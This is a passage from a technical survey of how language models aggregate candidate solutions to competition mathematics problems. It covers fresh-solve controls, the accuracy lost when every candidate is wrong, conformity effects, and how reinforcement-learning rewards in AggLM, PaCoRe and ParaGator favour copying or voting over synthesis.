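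The net value of the candidates is the aggregator's accuracy minus the accuracy of a fresh solve, within each group of sets:

$$\Delta(c) = A_{\text{agg}}(c) - A_{\text{fresh}}(c).$$

It measures the effect of the whole change of prompt, including its instructions and its length. The results, in percent, were:

| Correct candidates | Sets | Aggregation | Answers only | Fresh solve | Voting | Perfect selector | Net value |
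|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 0 | 0 | −12.3 |
| 1 | 128 | 67.2 | 53.9 | 43.0 | 15.6 | 100 | +24.2 |
| 2 or more | 124 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 96.0 | 100 | +29.0 |

When all four candidate solutions were wrong, the aggregator got 34 of 220 problems right. The same model got 61 of the 220 right when it solved them fresh, without reading the wrong solutions. The aggregator's 34 correct answers alone are therefore not evidence of synthesis.

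With two or more correct candidates, aggregation beat a fresh solve by 29 points, as one would expect from a model that often adopts an answer it has been shown. Voting scored higher still, without extra computation. It did better than aggregation on ten problems and worse on four, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Voting also benefits from how Farmanfarmaian built this group. Where a problem allowed it, sets with two, three and four correct candidates were equally likely, and voting rarely fails with three or four.

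Aggregation outscored every other practical method only when exactly one candidate was correct. In those cases it beat voting by more than 50 points, which is strong evidence that this model does more than count votes. It still missed the correct answer in a third of the sets that contained one.

### How firm the differences are

Sets from the same problem are not independent, so Farmanfarmaian averaged the results across each problem's sets and applied a sign test. This test counts the problems on which each arm did better, ignoring ties, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

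For the all-wrong sets, the p-value of 0.0118 corresponds to 16 problems favouring the fresh solve and 4 favouring aggregation. The other 35 problems were tied, so the result depends on only those 20. With two or more correct candidates, the p-value of 0.0044 corresponds to a split of 16 to 3 in favour of aggregation. With one correct candidate, the p-value of 0.0755 corresponds to a split of 18 to 8, also in favour of aggregation. The average gain in that group is large, but too many problems favoured the fresh solve for the difference to be statistically significant.

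These p-values need correcting because Farmanfarmaian collected the data in two stages. AIME alone gave a split of 8 to 2 on the all-wrong sets, with a p-value of 0.109. Under a rule set in advance, a value between 0.05 and 0.15 meant adding HMMT and testing again. Testing twice makes a false positive more likely, so Farmanfarmaian later reserved half of the usual 5% error rate for AIME alone and half for the combined data. The three tests on the combined data shared their half using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two. The corrected p-value for the all-wrong sets is 0.0236, just under the threshold of 0.025. If one of the 16 problems had been a tie instead, it would have been 0.038, which is above the threshold.

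A later rerun gives stronger evidence of the loss. Farmanfarmaian, who had not kept the original outputs, generated 1,416 new ones on the same sets. Aggregation again did worse than a fresh solve on the all-wrong sets, by 11.8 points under the original scoring rule, which counted the first answer in each output, and by 15.9 points (p < 0.0001) when the last answer counted instead. Because the rerun used the same 60 problems and candidates, it provides little evidence about whether the loss would appear elsewhere.

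### Where the loss occurs

The wrong candidates lowered accuracy mainly on problems that the model could otherwise solve. They made almost no difference on the 24 problems that it had failed in all 24 attempts. On the other 31 problems, the model got 57 of 124 sets right without candidates and 28 with them, so reading four wrong solutions roughly halved its accuracy.

The average loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Farmanfarmaian took four all-wrong sets from every problem with at least four wrong attempts, so a problem with only four wrong attempts out of 24 counts as much as one with 24. But four attempts picked at random from the first problem would all be wrong only about once in 10,000 draws. When attempts are picked at random, most all-wrong sets come from problems the model almost never solves, where there is little accuracy to lose.

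Giving the aggregator more wrong candidates did not help. On AIME, it found the correct answer for 25.0% of all-wrong sets of two, 22.2% of sets of four and 3.7% of sets of eight. Part of this drop occurs because larger sets come from harder problems, since only a problem with at least eight wrong attempts can supply a set of eight. But at every size, the aggregator scored 13 to 19 points below a fresh solve.

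### Why a negative average leaves room for synthesis

Farmanfarmaian checked whether this test can detect synthesis by running it on an artificial task in which the answer to each problem is the sum of two numbers. One candidate gives the first number and another gives the second, but both reach wrong final answers. The aggregator solved 76.7% of these problems, while the fresh-solve and answers-only arms solved none. The 4B model can therefore combine information from two wrong candidates, and the comparison can detect this when it happens often enough.

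However, adding two numbers is much easier than finding the correct steps in a failed competition proof. The artificial task also can't be solved without the candidates, whereas a real problem contains everything needed to solve it. The 76.7% result shows that the method works, but doesn't measure how often the model synthesizes on AIME.

The negative average doesn't give one either. Let $G$ be the number of all-wrong sets on which the aggregator was right and the fresh solve wrong, and let $L$ be the number on which the reverse happened. The totals fix only the difference:

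$$L - G = 61 - 34 = 27.$$

$G$ could be anything from 0 to 34. If it is 0, the aggregator was never correct on a set where the fresh solve failed, and it failed on 27 sets where the fresh solve was correct. If it is 34, all of the aggregator's correct answers came on sets where the fresh solve failed, and it failed on all 61 sets where the fresh solve was correct. Even knowing $G$ would not tell us how many answers were synthesized, because two runs on the same problem can differ by luck, and because the model may synthesize an answer that it could also have found unaided.

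A model can therefore synthesize on some sets and still do worse overall. The example of step reuse from recursive self-aggregation came from this same 4B model.

A positive average would not have shown how the model used the candidates. Wrong candidates could help a model by ruling out answers or by suggesting a method that it then carries out from scratch. The fresh-solve control shows whether reading the candidates helped, but explaining how requires other evidence.

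### Why wrong candidates might lower accuracy

When the model gave a wrong answer on an all-wrong HMMT set, that answer matched a candidate 89% of the time, compared with 51% for fresh solves that never saw the candidates. The gap on AIME was even wider. Copying could explain the lost accuracy, but the model may instead fall back on an answer from its prompt when it can't solve the problem, in which case it would have been wrong anyway. Farmanfarmaian found no significant correlation between how often outputs matched a candidate and how much accuracy a problem lost.

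To test whether the candidates' content mattered, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 12.7% with these off-topic solutions, 17.3% with the real candidates and 29.1% with none. The difference between the off-topic and real candidates could be due to chance. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from having four long solutions in the prompt, regardless of their content. Of the 192 wrong outputs in the off-topic condition, 104 matched an answer to a different problem. Scoring counted the first answer in each output, so some of these may be answers that the model only mentioned.

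In another experiment, Farmanfarmaian kept each candidate's working identical but moved its final answer into a separate field, then left the answer unchanged, hid it, or replaced it with a different wrong answer. Replacing the answers made the model 6.8 percentage points more likely to output one of the new values, a difference of about 15 outputs in 220. This is direct evidence that displaying an answer can make the model more likely to give that answer, even when the working beside it leads to a different one.

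Hiding the answers did not improve accuracy (estimated change −0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −5.0 to +3.6). This is only weak evidence that the answers do no harm, because the working often states the result before the end. Only two of the 55 problems had hidden answers that appeared nowhere else.

Differences in effort may matter more than any of this. On the all-wrong sets, the aggregator wrote an average of 1,737 tokens, compared with 8,310 for a fresh solve. Both had the same limit, so the aggregator usually stopped when it could have continued. In a separate timing test, the median aggregation call took 14 seconds and the median fresh solve took 56. A model that sees four finished solutions may treat the task as checking, accept a plausible answer and stop. This would also explain why off-topic solutions hurt performance so much. Making the aggregator write as much as a solver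 would test this and might remove some of the performance loss.

The unequal effort also limits how well the comparison measures compute use. The aggregator wrote a fifth as much as a fresh solve but read about 18,700 tokens, compared with 218 for the fresh solve.

### Whether the working adds anything to the answers

The cut candidates in the SSA experiment were missing their endings, whereas the answers-only arm removes the working and keeps the answers. In Farmanfarmaian's original results, aggregation scored 17.7 points higher than the answers-only arm when at least two candidates were correct, which suggested that the working was valuable. In the rerun, this lead was 16.1 points when the first answer was scored, but only 0.8 points when the last answer was scored.

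The change came mainly from the answers-only arm. In 24 of its outputs, the model ended with the correct answer, but the original rule had extracted an intermediate value from earlier in the output. The apparent benefit of reading the candidates' reasoning was therefore mostly a scoring error. With one correct candidate, including the reasoning added 13.3 points under the original rule, and that figure may be just as unreliable.

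The loss on all-wrong sets remained under the same check, and it was 9.9 points on the 178 sets that were all-wrong under both scoring rules. The gain over a fresh solve with two or more correct candidates also remained, though it fell from 29.0 to 24.2 points. However, the candidates all stopped at their first answer, and complete ones might help more.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReSolve*, got a different result from the thinking version of the same 4B model. Their system draws four candidate solutions. If all the candidates that reached an answer agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise the model reads the candidates and writes a new solution, up to three times. The system solved 100 of 130 competition problems, while voting over the same candidates solved 91. When the candidates' working was deleted, leaving only their answers and vote counts, the system solved 93. This version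 solved no problem that the full version had missed, although it wrote more than twice as many tokens during aggregation.

A split of seven problems to none is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but in three of the seven no candidate had reached an answer, so the answers-only version had no answers to use. Without those three, the split is four to none (p = 0.125). Including the working clearly helps when the candidates are unfinished, but there is only weak evidence that it helps once they have answers.

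One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how an unfinished candidate can help. The problem asks for a root of $P(x) = x^4 + 20x^3 + 29x^2 - 666x + 2025$, written in a particular form. None of the four attempts gave an answer, but one had found that

$$P(x) = (x^2 + 10x - 36)^2 + (x + 27)^2.$$

Setting this to zero gives $x^2 + 10x - 36 = \pm i(x + 27)$, and either sign leaves a quadratic equation. The aggregator checked the identity, solved the quadratic and got the right answer, 322. This meets the definition of synthesis, and the useful step is easy to identify.

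The system was less successful with finished solutions. In the candidate pool where it solved 100 problems, three of those problems had no correct candidate, and none of their candidates gave an answer. It solved none of the 13 other problems where the candidates gave conflicting answers that were all wrong.

### Fresh-solve controls for reasoning models and trained aggregators

Farmanfarmaian also tried the thinking version of the 4B model, but it answered too many problems correctly for the test to be very useful. Of its 240 candidate sets, 200 had at least two correct candidates, and the all-wrong sets came from only three problems. On the sets with at least two correct candidates, voting scored 98.0%, aggregation 96.0% and a fresh solve 84.0%, the same order as before. The fresh-solve score is probably too low, because 37 of the 240 fresh solves ran out of tokens without answering.

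A control in an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues appears to have the same weakness. They took the 58 of 160 problems on which the candidates disagreed or had no answer, and called the model once more on each. It solved 33 when it read the candidates and 26 when it saw only the problem. Voting also got 26. But the original candidates had averaged about 22,000 output tokens, while the fresh solves averaged about 15,800 under a limit of 16,384, so most of the fresh solves were probably cut off. Candidates that let a model finish sooner are useful in practice, but this comparison can't show that they would still help if the fresh solves had a high enough token limit. Some of the 58 candidate sets also contained a correct answer, so selection could account for the whole difference.

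For trained aggregators, the control is still missing where it matters most. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to combine candidates. The rate at which it produced a correct answer from all-wrong sets rose during training on both mathematics and code. They concluded that the model had learned genuine synthesis, because voting and random selection score zero on such sets. They do, but the rate would also rise if the model had become better at solving the problems itself.

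Other results in the same paper support that objection. Hu and colleagues found that untrained models often ignore the candidates on programming tasks and start again, which they call "Reasoning Solipsism". They also used the PaCoRe problems to train a different model as an ordinary solver, and its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.0% to 74.0%, so training on these problems can evidently improve solving even without candidates. Running each saved version of PaCoRe on the same problems without candidates would show how much of PaCoRe's rise is due to better solving.

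The available controls for trained models pool all candidate sets. Zhao and colleagues trained a solver on AggLM's problems, but it is a separate model, so it doesn't show what AggLM could do without candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their trained aggregator itself on single attempts. Based on its scores, the candidates added a net 9.1 points, up from 6.7 before training.

In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of solving and aggregation. On AIME 2025, it scored 61.3% with one long attempt and 70.4% when it worked from several shorter drafts. Both methods used the same number of tokens along the path to the final answer, but the second used additional tokens on drafts that it discarded.

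These gains show that trained aggregators do use the candidates. But many of the sets contained a correct candidate, so the aggregators could have achieved the entire gain by selecting it. It is not known whether training can turn the loss on sets with no correct candidate into a gain.

### Changing the order, adding copies and planting errors

Removing the candidates measures their total effect, and smaller changes can expose particular shortcuts. In the pen problem, A and B answer 69, C answers 71 and D answers 59. Shuffling the four candidates changes only their order, so an aggregator that then gives a different answer is sensitive to position. Adding two more copies of C gives 71 the most votes, three out of six, without adding any information, so an aggregator that switches to 71 is responding to repetition. Pure voting would pass the shuffling test but fail the copying test, so an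 evaluator needs both.

In the shuffling test, models that select one candidate often change their choice. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a text-to-SQL model, which turns questions into database queries, saw the same eight candidate queries in two orders. Even with a method designed to reduce the effect of order, it chose the same candidate only 29% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. The 29% figure may exaggerate the problem, because two differently written queries can return the same result.

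*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) describes a similar test on multiple-choice questions with many options. The later the correct option came, the less often it displaced an option that the model already preferred. Reversing the option labels didn't change this pattern, so the cause is position, not the label. If an aggregator had the same bias, its accuracy on sets with one correct candidate would depend on where that candidate appeared.

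Developers don't always check whether the order of the candidates affects the result. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which a judge reads the candidates three times, always in the same order. The paper lists this as a limitation. The three readings can agree because they share a bias, and shuffling the candidates between readings would take no extra computation.

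The evidence on copies and planted majorities comes mostly from studies of conformity, in which a model sees answers attributed to other agents. These studies mainly use general questions and models not trained to aggregate, so they show which shortcuts are likely rather than what AggLM or GSR would do. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a single assertion could sway a model about as much as a genuine majority. Agreement among candidates is good evidence only if they are independent, and a model that responds to copies in this way does not take that into account.

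*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, each additional wrong peer made models more likely to switch to the peers' answer. When the peers were unanimous, 84% of the answers that models abandoned on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were replaced with the peers' option. A single correct dissenter reduced switching by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 16 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The paper attributes this reduction to what the dissenter said, not to the break in unanimity. This is a sign of judgement, because the models responded to what peers said as well as to how many peers said it.

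*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that, across 12 models and nine tasks, larger and more accurate models were less likely to follow a unanimous wrong majority. Results from a 4B model may therefore overstate the problem for stronger aggregators. However, models also conformed more on harder tasks, which is where developers tend to use aggregation.

Persuasive but wrong working can mislead an aggregator that reads it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gave a model one planted wrong answer from a peer. The model was 22.6 percentage points more likely to adopt the answer when it came with wrong reasoning specific to the question than when it appeared alone. The reasoning also made the message longer, which may explain part of the effect. Evidence that an aggregator uses the candidates' working is therefore not enough to show that it judges the working well, since it may be relying on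 the wrong parts.

Planted errors don't always spread to the final output. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes a simulated court in which a lawyer's submission contains an error and the judge, a recent language model, also has the correct record. The judges adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three of the eight models produced 81 of the 111. The models may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record, much as an aggregator may solve a problem afresh instead of using the candidates. Under the ordinary prompt, they pointed out and corrected the error in only 9% of rulings. An instruction to confront errors raised this to 25% without changing how often they adopted the error. A model can reject a bad input without mentioning it, so an aggregator's silence about a flawed candidate is poor evidence that it missed the flaw.

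Replacing correct candidates with wrong ones has a much larger effect. Madaan and colleagues tested this on AIME problems with OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell sharply when only wrong solutions went forward to the next step, compared with a random selection, and it fell further for o3-mini. It rose when only correct solutions went forward. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Gemini's stronger ability to check its own work. But a random selection often includes a correct solution, so the fall reflects both the loss of that solution and any harm from the wrong ones. A third condition with no solutions would separate these effects.

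## What reinforcement learning teaches an aggregator

Most trained aggregators learned from a reward that depends only on the final answer. This reward reinforces whichever method is right most often on the training sets, whether or not it involves synthesis, so the choice of those sets strongly influences what the aggregator learns.

### Copying and synthesis earn the same reward

Suppose that on one candidate set an aggregator copies a candidate, synthesises an answer or solves the problem afresh. It takes route $j$ with probability $w_j$, and route $j$ gives the correct answer with probability $q_j$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_j w_j q_j$. In a simple model of training, each route has an adjustable score $s_j$, and $w_j$ is proportional to $e^{s_j}$. A small increase in one score then changes the expected reward at the rate

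$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_j} = w_j\,(q_j - J).$$

Training makes a route more likely if it succeeds more often than the aggregator does on average, and the effect is stronger for routes the aggregator already uses often. A real model adjusts the probabilities of tokens rather than whole routes, but its reward still depends only on whether the attempt succeeds.

Suppose a set contains one correct candidate, and the aggregator copies a candidate in 80% of its outputs, synthesises in 10%, and solves the problem from scratch in 10%. Copying is right 50% of the time, synthesis 30%, and solving from scratch 20%. The average reward is 0.45. Only copying scores above that average, so training makes it more common and the other two rarer, even though both sometimes work.

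When every candidate is wrong, copying always fails. If synthesis then succeeds 5% of the time and a fresh solve 10%, training makes both more common but reinforces fresh solving more than twice as strongly. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, a fresh solve was right on all-wrong sets nearly twice as often as an aggregated answer, so a reward for correct answers would have pushed that model towards ignoring the candidates.

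During training, an aggregator could earn the full reward for a solution with an error in its working, as an output published by Zhao and colleagues shows. In the problem, a shopper pays with coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents and always takes the largest coin that fits. The task is to count the totals from 1 to 1,000 cents for which this method uses the fewest possible coins. The answer is 610, and one of the eight candidates had it. AggLM's final solution correctly lists ten remainders, after division by 25, for which the method can fail. It then gives a formula for the number of totals with each remainder, $\lfloor (1000-r)/25 \rfloor + 1$. The formula equals 40 for all ten remainders, which would make the answer 600, but AggLM uses 39, the count in the correct candidate, and so arrives at 610. Zhao and colleagues present the example as verification followed by selection. AggLM did compare the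 candidates, but it also kept a candidate's number where its own formula gave a different one.

The reward doesn't require any visible comparison either, as SSA's outputs showed when they shrank to a placeholder and an answer.

### Sets that provide no learning signal

Under GRPO, the algorithm behind AggLM and SSA, every advantage is zero if all the outputs for a prompt succeed or all of them fail, so the set teaches nothing. With a success rate of $q$ and a group of $G$ outputs, the chance of a mixed group is

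$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G.$$

An aggregator with GSR's AIME24 recovery rate of 5.9% on all-wrong sets would produce at least one success in about 38% of groups of eight. On sets with one correct candidate, where GSR's accuracy was 60%, about 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures. An all-wrong set is therefore much less likely to contribute to training than a set where the aggregator can select the correct answer.

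The 38% figure is correct only if every all-wrong set is equally hard, which is an optimistic assumption. If the aggregator recovered half the time on 12% of the sets and never on the rest, its average recovery rate would still be about 5.9%, but only about 12% of groups would contain a success.

GRPO partly makes up for this by weighting rare successes heavily. When only one of eight outputs succeeds, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 0.4 for each success when seven succeed. A single recovery can noticeably change the model. But GRPO reinforces the whole output, whether the aggregator repaired a candidate or started again.

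Very easy sets are no more useful than very hard ones. If an aggregator is right 99% of the time, only 8% of its groups contain a failure. Trainers have good reason to remove sets at both extremes, but the middle range still contains many sets that an aggregator can solve by selection alone.

### AggLM's mix of easy and hard sets

Zhao and colleagues call a candidate set hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy if that answer is right. They kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones, which they give as a percentage of the hard sets. With no filtering, there were 270 easy sets for every 100 hard ones. These are AggLM's scores for each mixture, in percent:

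| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 68.9 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| 20 | 69.7 | 49.1 | 33.7 | 31.2 |
| 50 (the main version) | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| 270 (all of them) | 66.2 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Untrained model | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Majority voting | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |

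When training includes every easy set, the majority answer is right in 73% of the examples, so an aggregator that only voted would earn 73% of the available reward. The model trained on this mixture scores within about two points of voting on all four contests, as expected if it had learned to vote.

This version's closeness to voting doesn't prove that it learned to vote. The untrained model is also fairly close to voting, and this version may have learned little, since each batch contained fewer hard sets and many of the easy ones probably gave no learning signal. Comparing the model's answers with the most common answer in each set would settle the question, because a model that had learned to vote would return the most common answer even when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues report only the overall scores.

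Training on hard sets alone gives the lowest average of the trained versions, barely above the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. But adding just five easy sets for every hundred hard ones raised the average over the four contests by four points, and so few sets can hardly have made rewards much more frequent. The aggregator may instead have learned a shortcut that works only on hard sets. If the most common answer is always wrong in training, an aggregator can learn to reject it without losing reward, and it then fails on ordinary sets where the majority is right. A few easy sets would be enough to discourage this. We can't confirm this explanation from the scores, but measuring accuracy on sets where at least three-quarters of the candidates are correct would test it.

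Zhao and colleagues also trained one model both to solve problems and to aggregate, using a different prompt for each task. This version is valuable because the same weights can attempt the problems without candidates:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 |
| Untrained, aggregating | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
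| Trained on both tasks, one attempt | 49.1 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 34.3 |
| Trained on both tasks, aggregating | 70.0 | 49.4 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 45.7 |

Training raised the average accuracy of single attempts by 1.3 points and of aggregated answers by 4.2 points. Better problem-solving therefore explains at most a small part of the improvement in aggregated answers, and the rest must come from better use of the candidates. The averages include every kind of candidate set, so they don't show whether the model selected or synthesised.

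The skill also seems easy to learn. When Zhao and colleagues trained on two candidate sets per problem instead of 16, no contest score fell by more than half a point. Reinforcement learning may have mostly taught the model when to follow a majority, which it could learn from fairly little data. Learning to repair mathematical arguments would probably take more data.

### PaCoRe

Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and two universities, tried to build a training set on which simple shortcuts fail. They built their model, PaCoRe-8B, from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained to reason, first on 10.2 million example solutions and then with reinforcement learning on single attempts.

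The system attempts a problem many times in parallel and keeps only the conclusion that follows the working in each attempt. The model then reads the problem and these conclusions and writes a new solution. It can repeat this step, using several new solutions as the next candidates. The candidates are labelled "reference responses" in the prompt, and the model is instructed to analyse them and provide its own solution.

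For each training problem, the starting model wrote 24 candidates, and the aggregator saw a random selection of 16 to 24 of them. In the first stage, which lasted 250 training steps, Hu and colleagues kept a mathematics problem only if between one and eight of the 24 candidates were correct. For programming problems, they required an average accuracy above zero and below 15/24.

The second stage lasted another 450 steps. Hu and colleagues ran a partly trained version of the aggregator on the first-stage problems and kept only those it got right sometimes but not always, since the others would provide no learning signal.

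The first filter makes random choice a poor strategy, since it would earn at most a third of the reward on mathematics problems. Voting is harder to exclude, because it can succeed with very few correct candidates if the wrong ones all disagree. This probably happened often, because about 1,600 of the roughly 2,400 mathematics problems in the second stage were synthetic arithmetic exercises, such as multiplying two numbers of around 12 digits. Different errors in a long multiplication usually produce different wrong answers, so two correct answers out of 24 may be enough to win the vote. The second filter should have removed some of these problems, because a model that had learned to vote would nearly always get them right.

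The filters also leave few sets in which every candidate is wrong. If one candidate in the pool is correct, a random selection of 16 to 24 misses it about one time in six, and if two are correct, it misses both only about 3% of the time. So on mathematics the aggregator trained mainly on sets where a correct answer was present but in the minority. This gave it good practice at selecting a correct answer, but much less at repairing sets that had none.

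Hu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) rather than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces outputs that do better than predicted. They drew 64 outputs for each problem in a batch. At GSR's recovery rate of 5.9%, about 98% of such groups would contain a success, so PaCoRe could learn from rare recoveries far more often than AggLM could with groups of eight. For programs, the reward also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, so an aggregator could be rewarded for improving a broken program without fully fixing it.

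#### PaCoRe's results against voting

Hu and colleagues compared PaCoRe with voting over attempts by the starting model. The scores are percentages, and IMO-AnswerBench is a set of olympiad problems with short answers:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | Tokens per HMMT problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 84.1 | 75.4 | 64.6 | 48,000 |
| Voting over 4 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 69.7 | 193,000 |
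| Voting over 16 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 72.1 | 773,000 |
| Voting over 256 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 73.0 | 12.4 million |
| PaCoRe with 4 candidates | 89.7 | 88.1 | 76.1 | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe with 16 candidates | 92.5 | 92.9 | 77.3 | 869,000 |
| PaCoRe with 32, then 4 | 93.7 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 1.8 million |

With four candidates, PaCoRe beats majority voting over 256 candidates on two of the three tests and nearly matches it on the third, using about 2% as many tokens. It is evidently doing something better than counting answers.

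But several factors could explain the result of this comparison. PaCoRe-8B had 700 more training steps than the model that supplied the votes. In the published design, it writes the candidates as well as the final answer, so the candidates may be better. Hu and colleagues don't report PaCoRe-8B's single-attempt accuracy or a selection ceiling for its candidates.

Token counts suggest that PaCoRe's final answer is long enough to solve the problem again. On HMMT, PaCoRe uses 243,000 tokens with four candidates and 869,000 with 16, including the final answer. If the final answer is equally long in both cases, each candidate takes about 52,000 tokens and the final answer about 34,000. The final answer is then about two-thirds as long as a full attempt, compared with a third for AggLM. PaCoRe's outputs also grew longer during training. The extra length could equally come from careful checking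 or from solving the problem again.

#### The rise on all-wrong sets

Better problem solving could explain why PaCoRe's rate of correct answers rises on sets where every answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues plot this rate as a curve but don't give the numbers in the text. The training filter adds two more complications.

A mathematics problem entered training only if at least one of the starting model's 24 attempts succeeded. So even when every attempt selected from a problem's pool was wrong, the model would have had some chance of solving that problem from scratch.

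Hu and colleagues also changed the filter after step 250, dropping the problems that their partly trained aggregator never solved. If they measured the rate on the training sets, as their averages over 100-step intervals suggest, it would have risen at that point even if the model had not improved. Measuring it on a fixed collection of all-wrong sets would avoid this problem.

Hu and colleagues also counted words such as "reference" in the outputs. On programming problems, these words were almost absent at the start of training and became steadily more common. This fits their view that the untrained model ignored the candidates and training taught it to consult them. The increase is at least a sign that the trained model read the candidates, although a model can mention a candidate without using it.

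#### What the ablations test

Several experiments remove or change one part of PaCoRe. Running attempts in parallel used tokens more effectively than a chain in which each attempt revises the last. When whole attempts were passed on instead of just their conclusions, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, because the text filled the context window, the limit on how much the model can read at once. Training with a variable number of candidates, between eight and 16, gave 85.2% on HMMT, against 83.6% to 84.2% for fixed sizes of four, eight or 16, a difference of at most half a problem out of 30.

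None of these experiments tests the accuracy filter, the part meant to produce synthesis. Training the same model on unfiltered sets would show whether the filter matters. AggLM's results suggest that it does, but also that removing too many easy sets can hurt performance. PaCoRe succeeded with mostly wrong candidates while AggLM's hard-only version failed, possibly because PaCoRe's filter allows sets in which the most common answer is correct, so rejecting that answer is sometimes wrong.

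The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a model that also reads images. It keeps problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all, then checks that the model still succeeds only some of the time when it reads 16 to 24 of those attempts. The filtering keeps the rewards mixed but, like PaCoRe's second stage, doesn't control whether the successes come from selection, synthesis or solving the problem again.

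### ParaGator and the reward for candidates

AggLM and PaCoRe learn to aggregate candidates that a fixed earlier model generated. In March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained candidate generation and aggregation together. Facebook Research's *ParaGator*, a shorter web account of the same work, identifies two problems with fixed candidates. They differ from the candidates the aggregator will later receive, and they are often redundant.

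In ParaGator, one model writes a group of candidates and then aggregates them. The aggregated answer earns the usual reward for being correct, while the candidates' reward depends on pass@k. For a group of $N$ candidates with $N_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong ones, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \mu, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - \mu - \binom{N_{\text{wrong}}-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N-1}{k-1},$$

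where $\mu$ is the average pass@k reward over all subsets of k candidates from the group.

Suppose $N = 8$ and $k = 4$. If one candidate is correct, the pass@k reward gives it an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong candidate an advantage of −0.07. If four are correct, the advantages shrink to 0.014 for correct candidates and −0.014 for wrong ones. With four correct, the ordinary reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, would give 0.5 and −0.5 and keep pushing the model towards the solutions it already finds. The pass@k reward pushes much less once a correct answer is likely to be among the four, so training puts less pressure on the model to make all its attempts alike.

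Aggarwal and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no previous training in following instructions. All the trained versions used the same 10,000 mathematics problems. The figures are averages over HMMT 2025, AIME 2025, the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO) and OlympiadBench, in percent:

| Training | One attempt | Pass@4 | After one aggregation | Gain over one attempt |
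|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 14.3 | −1.1 |
| Solving only | 24.9 | 33.6 | 26.5 | +1.6 |
| Aggregation only, fixed candidates | 19.7 | 27.4 | 25.5 | +5.8 |
| Both, each rewarded by pass@1 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 26.7 | +1.7 |
| ParaGator | 26.2 | 37.2 | 30.3 | +4.1 |

The paper lists an average pass@4 of 33.19 for ParaGator, but ParaGator's four contest scores average 37.24. The 33.19 is the average for the version in the row above, where that cell is blank.

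The last two versions differ only in how they reward the candidates, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pass@k reward. It raised pass@4 by 4.0 points and the final score by 3.6. ParaGator's advantage therefore comes, at least in large part, from giving the aggregator better sets of candidates. A selector could benefit from such sets as much as a synthesiser could.

The version that trained only the aggregator closed the largest share of the gap between a single attempt and pass@4. Its gain of 5.8 points covered about three-quarters of that gap, compared with about 37% for ParaGator. After three rounds of aggregation, it still finished second to ParaGator, at 31.5% to 34.0%, because its candidates were much worse.

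Aggarwal and colleagues also describe a version that trains only the aggregator but uses candidates from the current model, though they report no scores for it. Those scores would help show whether up-to-date candidates matter by themselves, because the published comparisons don't separate their effect from that of training the model to solve problems.

An experiment without any training supports the idea that varied candidates help aggregation. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, from 0.6 to 1.0 when Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote its candidates. Average single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 65.8%, pass@4 rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, and accuracy after aggregation rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. The differences are small, but any real gain must have come from the candidates, because the aggregation step was unchanged.

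#### A stronger starting model

The same versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model that already follows instructions and reasons well, give a slightly different picture. Here the training problems came from a new collection of graduate-level mathematics and physics. PrincipiaBench is a related test of 2,558 problems whose answers are objects such as equations and matrices. The scores are averages, in percent:

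| Training | Contests, one attempt | Contests, aggregated | PrincipiaBench, one attempt | PrincipiaBench, aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 51.4 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Solving only | 54.2 | 58.8 | 49.8 | 57.1 |
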